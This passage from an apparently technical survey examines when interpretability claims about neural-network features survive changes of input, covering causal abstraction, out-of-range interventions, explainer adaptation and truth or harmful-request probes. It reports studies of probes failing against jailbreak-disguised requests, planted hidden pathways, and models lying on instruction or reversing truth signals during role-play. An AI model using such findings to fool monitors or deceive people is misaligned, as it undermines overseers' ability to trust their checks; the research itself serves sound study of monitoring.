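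None of these kinds of evidence is enough by itself to extend a claim to new inputs. Even counterfactual evidence concerns a single run. Joshi and colleagues consider such evidence very hard to obtain because it requires a model of what to hold fixed while one thing changes. That seems too pessimistic about changes to activations, since we can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and calculate exactly what it would have produced. It is much harder to know what activation the network would have had if a property such as "the request is harmful" had been absent.

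In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues accept that some of this mismatch may be convention, since researchers often use "encodes" without meaning anything causal.

For extending a result, they recommend the theory of transportability, which Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to determine when a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another. Here is a simple case. Suppose that adding a vector makes a model refuse 90% of requests about weapons and 10% of medical requests, all of which it would otherwise have answered. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the effect is 50%. If 80% of users' requests are about weapons and the rest are medical, we can predict an effect of

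$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 74\%$$

We can make this prediction without a new experiment if we assume that the vector works equally well on users' weapons requests and on those in the test set. That may be false if the users have learned to disguise their requests, and doing the calculation helps us see that we should check this assumption.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model, such as a short algorithm, correctly describes a more complicated one, such as a neural network. Its definition already refers to inputs and interventions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) presents the strictest version, exact transformation, which uses three translations from the network to the algorithm. One, $\delta$, translates inputs. Another, $\omega$, translates interventions. The third, $\tau$, translates total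 settings, which assign a value to every variable. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(M_i(b)\big) = M^*_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

Here $M_i(b)$ is the setting that the network reaches on input $b$ under intervention $i$, and $M^*$ is the algorithm. In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. "Every" refers to a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, so adding to either set can make a true claim false.

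Researchers usually test for this with interchange interventions, in which they copy part of the activations from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three digits, and we think it adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain group of activations. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copy that group from the second run into the first. If we are right, the first run should now give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The share of these interventions that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that with large networks, researchers can in practice aim only for an approximate fit.

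This accuracy depends on which inputs we test. Suppose the network actually stores 10 whenever the first two digits add up to more than 10. If we test only digits up to 5, every swap gives the predicted answer. If we test digits from 0 to 9, 36 of the 100 pairs add up to more than 10, and the accuracy drops to 64%. Both figures correctly describe the same network. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) similarly recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that varies by context.

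An effective realist should like this definition because it makes the truth of an explanation relative to inputs and interventions, but it does not help us choose them. In the example, the swaps insert only values that the network produced on some other input, so a perfect score would be no evidence of what happens if we write the value 15 into the group.

### Interventions that leave the natural range

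*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments in which researchers multiplied a feature's activity by up to 15. Suppose an SAE entry's coefficient was between 0 and 4 on all the texts that researchers used to label it. If they set it to 60, later layers receive an activation unlike any they have processed before. The response of those layers shows how the network behaves when the coefficient is 60, but it is poor evidence about what the entry does when its coefficient is 4.

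An intervention can also move activations outside their natural range without making any number large. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps must produce such a point for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. They also examined three common intervention methods in real networks, including swapping learned directions and replacing activations with an SAE's approximations, and found that all three produced activations distributed differently from the natural ones.

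Often this does no harm. If the next layer ignores the direction in which an activation has moved, the network behaves as before. The dangerous case is one in which the change activates a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with activations of four numbers and two classes:

- Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
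- Class B has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for all four activations. We try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations. The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. A positive output from any unit makes the network answer "A", and the other units output 0 for this activation. So the intervention succeeds, but through a unit that plays no part in how the network classifies A inputs.

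Such a change can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. A signal of 0.8 is too weak to produce "C" on natural inputs, but after the intervention the unit's output adds to the signal and the network answers "C". Someone who tested the intervention only without the signal would think that it reliably produces "A".

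One might respond by allowing only interventions that keep activations close to natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this restriction would work. They planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an unusual activation could switch them on. By disabling the pathways, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

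Distance from the natural activations was a bad guide to whether an intervention's success depended on a planted pathway. In one task, the interventions were supposed to change whether the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". In only 21–46% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, was a success that depended on a planted pathway further from the nearest natural activation than one that did not. Using greater distance to identify the pathway-dependent success was therefore worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can determine the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a success without one often needs a larger change.

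Checking an intervention's effects on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron after the intervention to stay within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test ranked the pairs correctly in 82–100% of comparisons when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the figure was 39–70% in the three larger models. So a limit on interventions should cover their effects on later layers, but it may still miss some unnatural combinations.

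These pathways are artificial, so we can't infer from the results how often natural ones mislead researchers. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. That is reassuring, but with planted pathways the same check detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which every neuron stayed in range. Another result from the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B was more concerning. When Liu and Chen searched for directions that changed its choice between singular and plural verbs, excluding the direction they had already found, about 30% of the successes seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons.

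How strict $I$ has to be depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues stress that whether unnatural activations are harmful depends on what a researcher wants to show. Suppose adding a vector makes the model refuse. Whether the refusal comes about in the usual way matters a great deal if the claim is that the model itself uses the vector to decide when to refuse, but not if the claim is only that adding the vector causes refusal.

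### The faithfulness gap

The remaining method is to limit the statistics of the activations. Its advantage is that a computer can check the limit on new inputs without labels or anyone having to identify the property that matters. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose such a statistic and use it to repair explainers after a distribution shift.

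They start from the second moment of the activations, which is the average of $hh^\top$ over the inputs:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[hh^\top\big]$$

For activations with two numbers, $M$ is a table of four averages: the square of the first number, the square of the second, and the product of the two, which appears twice. The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue is the average squared projection of the activations onto its eigenvector, so directions in which the activations are large have large eigenvalues. The active subspace is the set of all linear combinations of the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the researcher chooses $r$.

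An SAE's dictionary also has $r$ main directions, in which its entries are most concentrated, and Lim and colleagues call the space they span the explainer subspace. Each subspace has a projection matrix $\Pi$, which replaces an activation with the nearest point in the subspace. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the explainer's projection matrix and that of the active subspace on the new inputs:

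$$\Delta = \big\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\big\|_F$$

The subscript $F$ means we square all the numbers in the matrix, add the squares and take the square root. The gap is 0 if the subspaces are the same and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

Lim and colleagues prove two propositions about it. The first limits how far the active subspace can move when the second moment changes:

$$\big\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}}\big\|_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\big\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\big\|_F$$

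$\gamma$ is the difference between the eigenvalues ranked $r$ and $r+1$. If $\gamma$ is small, the subspace is poorly defined and a slight change in the inputs might move it a long way.

The second proposition is about the loss from projecting the new activations onto the explainer subspace, meaning the average squared distance between an activation and its projection. The lowest possible loss is $L_{\text{best}}$, which we would get from the active subspace. The excess loss satisfies

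$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L_{\text{dec}} - L_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$. The proof rests on a simple idea. The explainer subspace has only $r$ dimensions, so whatever share of the active directions it misses, it wastes on less active ones. The total misplaced share is $\Delta^2/2$, and each unit of it costs at least $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ and at most $\lambda_1 - \lambda_d$.

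For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, $r$ is 1, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 on both old and new inputs. The active direction is (1, 0) on the old inputs, which the explainer has learned, and is rotated by 30 degrees on the new ones. For a single direction, the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times the sine of the angle, which is 0.707. The average squared length of an activation is 4 + 1 = 5. The new active direction retains 4 of this and loses 1. The old direction retains $4\cos^2 30° + 1\sin^2 30° = 3.25$ and loses 1.75, so the excess loss is 0.75. Both limits in the second proposition also equal $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$, because two eigenvalues have only one difference between them.

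The first proposition is much less informative here. The second moment has changed by 2.12, so the limit on the gap is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.12 = 1.41$. That is twice the true value and the largest gap two directions can have, so we learn nothing from it. The second moment can also change without any rotation. If all activations doubled, every eigenvalue would quadruple, but the active direction would stay the same.

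A limit on these statistics has two further weaknesses. It applies only to batches of inputs, since we can't estimate an active subspace from a single activation. It also ignores what the activations mean. Suppose factual answers have the activation (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), in equal numbers. If they swapped activations on new inputs, a probe along (1, 0) would get every answer wrong, but the second moment would be the same. Reversals like those after role-play could occur without exceeding any such limit.

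### Adapting an explainer to new inputs

Lim and colleagues' Geometry-Adaptive Explainer adapts an existing dictionary to new inputs by changing only the directions that the decoder adds up. The encoder stays the same, so any given input activates the same entries with the same coefficients. The method first rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace, using the rotation that keeps it closest to the original. It then adjusts the directions to approximate the new activations better, with penalties for leaving the subspace and for moving far from the rotated dictionary. Both steps have exact formulas. The method needs only a few thousand unlabelled activations and takes half a second for GPT-2 Small.

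The main tests used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, Lim and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder, which predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input. They then tested both on three kinds of new input: web text from after the model's training, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models hallucinate. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used a public SAE and only the hallucination prompts.

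Their main causal measure is comprehensiveness. They replace the network's activation with the explainer's approximation and record the network's score for a target word. Then they remove the 32 most important entries and record how far the score falls. Comprehensiveness is this fall divided by the fall from removing all the entries. If the score is 10 with all entries, 6 with none and 7 without the top 32, comprehensiveness is 3/4. It can exceed 1, because removing 32 entries sometimes lowers the score more than removing all of them. The table lists results for the original explainer, the best rival method and the adapted explainer, in that order.

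| Model and explainer | Newer web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 1.017 / 1.476 / 1.494 | 1.025 / 1.542 / 1.618 | 0.737 / 0.921 / 0.963 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE | 0.796 / 0.856 / 0.871 | 0.667 / 0.797 / 0.809 | 1.134 / 1.276 / 1.303 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 1.091 / 1.315 / 1.354 | 0.828 / 1.297 / 1.652 | 1.021 / 1.530 / 1.693 |
| Pythia-1.4B, SAE | 1.536 / 1.681 / 1.677 | 1.690 / 1.848 / 1.946 | 1.425 / 1.880 / 1.885 |
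| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | – | – | 0.789 / 0.791 / 0.794 |

The adapted explainer came first in 12 of 13 cases, although most rivals trained on far more data. It also reproduced the network's predictions better than the original explainer in every case. But many of its leads over the best rival were small, and for Llama it improved on the original by less than 1%. Lim and colleagues also chose the method's settings separately for each case, using the same scores on other prompts from the same source, which may have given the method an advantage.

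Some of the improvement is not due to a shift. When Lim and colleagues adapted the explainers to fresh text from the original training source, comprehensiveness still increased, for example from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder. They think each sample has its own geometry, which the method picks up. Another possible explanation is that the second step tends to raise this score on any text. The gains for this transcoder were at least twice as large under a real shift.

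### Closing the gap can make an explanation worse

The most important result comes from an experiment in which they tried the two steps separately, using the GPT-2 transcoder and the hallucination prompts.

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original explainer | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjustment only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

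Geometric alignment is not enough to make an explanation faithful. The rotation alone closed the gap completely, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The version with both steps had the highest score, although it reopened part of the gap.

The gap is defined by comparing whole subspaces, so it ignores where individual entries point within them. A direction and its opposite have the same projection matrix, so reversing every entry in the dictionary would leave the gap unchanged, even though each entry would then push the network's output the wrong way. In this experiment $r$ was 32, and infinitely many rotations would have closed the gap equally well. The rotation also squeezed 24,576 entries into 32 of the 768 dimensions, which probably removed information that the network uses.

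Rotation alone is not always harmful. In four of the six SAE cases for GPT-2 and Pythia, the adapted explainer was only the rotated dictionary, and it still scored higher than the original. In those cases $r$ was 512 or 1,024, so the rotation discarded much less. Lim and colleagues prove that causal scores can change only by a limited amount if adaptation leaves the ranking of the entries unchanged, but the proof does not establish whether the change is an improvement. They do not claim that projection loss and causal scores are equivalent.

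The gap works fairly well as a limit on $D$ for the GPT-2 transcoder. With $r$ at 64, the gap was 5.89 on the original inputs, 6.17 on newer web text, and almost 10 on financial filings and hallucination prompts. A claim restricted to batches of inputs with a gap below 7 would cover the web text and exclude the filings and hallucination prompts. The gap is less useful for the GPT-2 SAE, where it was already 9.76 on the training inputs and about 11 on the filings and hallucination prompts. Two random subspaces of this size would have a gap of about 10.8, so the SAE's main directions overlapped little with the active subspace even before the shift. Because its dictionary spans the whole activation space, the SAE can approximate an activation well without having its entries concentrated where the activations are largest.

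### Whether an adapted entry is the same feature

Suppose an entry represented nationality on web text, and we have since adapted the dictionary to the hallucination prompts. The entry has the same number in the dictionary and is active on the same inputs as before, but it now adds a different direction. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an entry's meaning or effects may change even when the coefficients are kept fixed.

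In one example from Lim and colleagues, the next word should be "American". They took three entries and calculated how much these directly raised the scores of 20 nationality words, compared with 10 unrelated words. With the original directions, the total was −0.55, so the entries favoured the unrelated words. With the adapted directions and the same coefficients, it was +1.39. But they had chosen these entries for their effects after adaptation, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

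A fairer test used the original explainer to choose three entries each for nationalities, first names and professions, then tracked them on new prompts. In 93–96% of cases, an entry's effect had the same sign before and after adaptation, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.86–0.93. The average effect increased slightly, from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities. So these nine entries had largely the same effects after adaptation, although we can't assume this of the other 24,000 or so.

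In the schema, adaptation changes $v$, so it produces a new feature claim. That doesn't settle whether both directions represent the same property. Adaptation can change what an entry does, but not when it is active. If the nationality entry is active on street names in financial filings, it will still be active on them after adaptation, and no choice of direction will make it represent nationality there.

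We could write a single claim with one direction for web text and another for the new inputs, much as a crosscoder entry has a different direction for each layer. We would then need evidence that the network moved the property from one direction to the other. The rotation does not provide this evidence, because Lim and colleagues chose the one closest to the original dictionary, which is a reasonable convention rather than a finding about the network. We could test the claim better with pairs of texts that differ only in whether they mention a nationality, some in the style of web pages and some in the style of the new inputs. If the difference in activations pointed along the old direction for the web-style pairs and along the adapted direction for the others, we would have good reason to call it the same feature.

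## What becomes of a feature claim when the inputs change

Suppose that someone fits a probe to film reviews, finds that it separates praise from criticism, and concludes that its direction represents positive opinion. When they apply the same probe to company reports, it does no better than guessing. The claim fails on the new inputs, but there are four possible verdicts on why:

- The feature is absent. At this layer, the network does not represent opinions in company reports.
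- The feature has moved. The network still represents opinions, but along another direction.
- The direction has changed its meaning. It represents opinion in film reviews and something else in company reports, such as whether profits rose.
- The label was wrong from the start. Even in film reviews, the direction represented something else, such as informal language, which usually accompanied praise.

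A wrong label is the worst outcome for the original claim, because it makes the claim false even within its regime. Under the other verdicts, the claim still holds for film reviews, and we learn only where its regime ends. More than one verdict can be correct. For example, the network might now represent opinion with a different direction and use the old one to represent profits.

### Telling the verdicts apart

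The obvious next step is to fit a new probe to the new inputs. The table shows what we would expect under each verdict and which further test would help confirm that verdict. "Home" means the inputs used to fit the original probe.

| Verdict | Old direction on the new inputs | New probe on the new inputs | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | carries no information about the property | fails too | the network's answers show no sign of the property either |
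| moved | fails | succeeds | changes along the new direction have the effects that changes along the old one had at home |
| changed meaning | tracks another property | may succeed or fail | at home, the score follows the original label where the two properties differ |
| wrong label | tracks another property | may succeed or fail | at home, the score follows the other property where the two differ |

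It is hard to show that a network doesn't represent a property, because a better probe might always succeed where ours failed. But a very complicated probe may compute the property from other information in the activations, in which case its success would not show that the network represents the property.

Many studies report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair wrongly. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, then applied them to HaluEval, whose items have a different format. The AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than chance, but a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions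 of the old and new probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Cho, Wu and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness is present but lies along a different direction.

A new probe's success does not prove this, because the probe will use anything that separates correct from incorrect answers in the new data, including their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares truth probes with classifiers given only the text's wording. One such classifier, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, got every statement wrong when tested on "smaller than". It had probably learned to label a statement true if the bigger number comes first. So a score below chance can come from a superficial cue that has reversed, even if the network does not represent truth.

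The cosine can also mislead us about whether a feature has moved. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probes' weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a different measure:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on the test inputs, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those inputs. Suppose an activation has two independent components with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.32, which suggests different directions, but their scores have a correlation above 0.999, so they are almost the same readout for these inputs. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe fitted to one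 worked on the other, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

To tell a change of meaning from a wrong label, we have to go back to the inputs the feature claim was based on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes in Llama 3.1 8B to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on the original kind of statement, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0. This makes sense if the direction represents whether the city and the country belong together, since a negated statement is true when they do not. In the middle layers, probes fitted to the same statements also worked on the negated ones.

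So "truth" was probably the wrong label for the early layers, even on the home statements. We can't confirm this with the home statements alone, because a statement like "Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and the country belong together. The argument for the new label is that "belong together" is simple and covers both kinds of statement, whereas "truth" needs an exception for negation. We should be careful with this argument, because we could cover any two sets of inputs by joining two labels with "or". A new label is more convincing if it also predicts the scores on a third set of inputs that played no part in choosing it.

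### Neuron 221 and simplified models

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before SAEs were common. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early transformer. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

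This neuron was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 unrelated patterns per neuron across more than 600,000 sentences from four collections. They also had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten top sentences for neurons and for random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of ten random sentences. So they found patterns about as often for random directions, which nobody had reason to consider features, as for neurons.

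Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, and annotators notice what that cluster has in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest cluster changes from one collection to another. We should conclude that many of these labels were wrong from the start, because ten extreme sentences are weak evidence about a direction even within the collection they come from.

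Some directions seemed to have a meaning that held only within one collection. To test for this, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five random numbers rise or fall steadily in 2 of their 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, but only 1.9% did so in all four collections. They use the term "dataset-level concept" for a concept that is tied to a direction only in the region of one dataset, which is close to what an effective realist means by a feature with a regime.

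Similar failures affect explanations of a whole network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replaced parts of trained transformers with simpler versions and compared the simplified model's behavior with the original's. The two usually matched on inputs like the training data but diverged on inputs that required applying the same rules in new ways. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the simplified model failed, and sometimes the simplified model did better. The second kind of mismatch may be harder to notice, because the simplified model makes the network seem to have learned a neater rule than it has.

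### Harmful requests with new disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help probes survive a distribution shift. They trained probes to detect harmful user requests from activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a set of test prompts, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words a request contained.

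The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set had 1,014. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous framings that the training data did not include. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe that used a single SAE entry did not fit the training data well. A probe that used about 20 entries fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones.

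Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful entries would be less likely than a full set of weights to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. One explanation is that the SAE loses relevant information. Probes fitted to the SAE's approximations scored only 0.0018 lower than probes fitted to the original activations on ordinary test prompts, but 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the network's concepts, or that the SAE contains entries for accidental cues that are just as easy to use.

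The ordinary probe still worked with the same direction, so the harmful-intent feature had neither disappeared nor moved, and none of the four verdicts applies to it here. A different claim failed, namely that a particular combination of SAE entries represents harmful intent. An effective realist would give that claim a different regime from the claim about the probe's direction, even though both are about the same property at the same layer.

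The SAE did help the researchers avoid a wrong label. In an early version of the data, an entry for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. If they had not noticed this, they might have fitted a "harmful intent" probe that partly detected punctuation, and testing it on similar data would not have revealed the mistake.

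Other comparisons of SAEs and ordinary probes under distribution shift are less one-sided. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well each detects whether a question is answerable. Ordinary probes did better than SAE entries on the kind of data used for fitting, but the performance of both varied a lot on four other datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested probes under four difficult conditions, including distribution shift. SAEs sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

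### A factuality probe over the course of a conversation

In these cases, researchers moved a probe from one dataset to another, but the factuality probe that Lampinen and colleagues fitted to Gemma 3 27B failed within a single three-turn conversation. In the first turn, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model replies that it is not. In the other two, the model answers a question wrongly, for example by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The announcement alone made the probe much worse at separating factual from false answers, and adding the two wrong answers reversed its scores. A direction fitted to questions about ethics also reversed. Both results recurred with Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

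The researchers then tested the refitted probe, whose training data included opposite-day questions, after two longer conversations. One was an excerpt from a published conversation with a chatbot about its consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers inserted the text as if it had.

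The table compares Gemma's answers with the probe's margin, which is positive if factual answers score higher overall than false ones. The percentages are for Gemma's own answers, not for the probe.

| Preceding text | Questions | Correct answers | Margin of the refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | general facts | 99.0% | positive |
| opposite day | general facts | 11.8% | positive |
| consciousness conversation | general facts | 95.0% | positive |
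| chakras conversation | general facts | 95.0% | positive |
| none | consciousness | 86.4% | positive |
| consciousness conversation | consciousness | 36.4% | negative |
| none | chakras | 77.8% | positive |
| chakras conversation | chakras | 0% | negative |

In both conversations, the margin reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The generic questions included some about the model's identity, though, and Gemma's accuracy on these fell from 90% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. The factual answer to a question about subjective experience, such as "Do you experience qualia?", is debatable. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the change was even greater for them.

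The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it did not depend on using someone else's text. In another experiment, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin went back and forth depending on whose turn it was. When the researchers added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions partly recovered.

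Stories changed the scores much less than conversations did. The science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun hardly changed them, and a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model changed them somewhat more. The reversals were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

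In their steering experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added a direction to Gemma's activations. The direction, fitted at the token before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely to say "yes" to chakra questions after the chakras conversation. Someone who had tested the intervention only in the consciousness conversation could have concluded that it works in long conversations generally.

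The researchers interpret this as role-play and see no need to assume that the model's knowledge or beliefs have changed. They caution that they tested few conversations and few concepts, and that asking a question may alter the role. They also did not find the mechanism behind the changes.

### Which verdict fits the factuality direction

The refitted probe still worked on generic questions, so factuality is not absent from long conversations altogether. It may still be absent for chakra questions, even if false answers consistently score higher than factual ones and we can recover the facts by reversing the scores. If the character always gives the false answer and the direction represents only what the character would say, the scores would be reversed even if the network had no separate representation of the facts. To find out whether it has one, we would need to fit a new probe in the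 middle of such conversations, using questions on which the character is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Lampinen and colleagues did not do this.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, offers some evidence that features move in such cases. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about factual statements. Under each instruction, they measured the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. The two directions were almost parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first became separable, diverged in the middle layers, and were nearly opposite by the late layers. A classifier fitted separately under each instruction could still separate true statements from false ones. The same thing happened with many wordings of the instruction, and when the model had to agree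 with a user's mistaken opinion.

When two directions are exact opposites, "the feature has moved" and "the direction has changed its meaning" can describe the same observation. A simpler possible description is that the direction in the late layers represents the answer the model is about to give. For a true statement, that answer is "true" when the model is honest and "false" when it is lying. One label would then cover both instructions, and "factuality" would be the wrong label for these layers even in the honest condition. The early layers, where the directions agree, would be a better place to look for a representation of the facts.

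Yang and colleagues have some causal evidence that fits this. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, over runs in which the model lied, then inserted those averages into honest runs. This pushed both the answer and the direction towards those of the lying runs, while doing the same with random heads had almost no effect. They say this suggests that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but they don't claim that the rotation itself makes the model lie.

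The first factuality probe in Gemma also seems to have been mislabeled from the start, since it behaved as if it tracked the response expected in the context. That label doesn't fit the refitted probe, whose margin stayed positive on opposite day even though Gemma gave mostly wrong answers. The other label suggested earlier, what the current character treats as true, fits better. Someone playing opposite day knows the facts and says the reverse, while a character who preaches about chakras believes in them. This label would explain the opposite-day result and the reversals after the longer conversations. It would also explain why the margin went back and forth during the argument, when the facts had not changed.

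If so, other models should also assign high truth scores to what a character believes. The evidence is mostly against this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether. In one method, they trained the model on 300 answers in character. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of such claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Prompting the model to play the character also had little effect on the probe's scores, although the model stayed in character in every identity test.

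The conversations may explain the difference. Gemma's context contained a long discussion in which its character had already asserted claims like those in the questions, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly told the model who it was or gave it biographical facts. We could test this by having Darwin argue for the ether over several turns before measuring the score. Or Gemma and Llama may simply differ. We have good reason to think that the refitted direction does not represent factuality in the chakras conversation, but until someone checks, we do not know whether its meaning changed there or whether "factuality" was never the right label.

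### A wider regime or a different feature

Refitting the probe changed its direction and made it work on a wider range of inputs. We could say that the researchers found a better estimate of the same feature, or that they found a different feature. A small calculation supports the second description.

Let $f$ be 1 if an answer is factual and −1 if it is false. Let $d$ be 1 on an ordinary day and −1 on opposite day. Then $e = f \times d$ is 1 if the answer is the one the context calls for and −1 if it is not. Suppose the activation is the pair $(e, 0.5f)$, so the network represents both properties, but $e$ more strongly. On ordinary days, factual answers have the activation (1, 0.5) and false ones (−1, −0.5), and a probe fitted on those days with a penalty on large weights will use the direction (1, 0.5). On opposite day, the probe's scores reverse sign. A factual answer has the activation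 (−1, 0.5), so it scores −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, and a false answer scores 0.75. If we refit the probe on both kinds of day, it will use the direction (0, 1), which gives factual answers 0.5 and false ones −0.5 on either kind.

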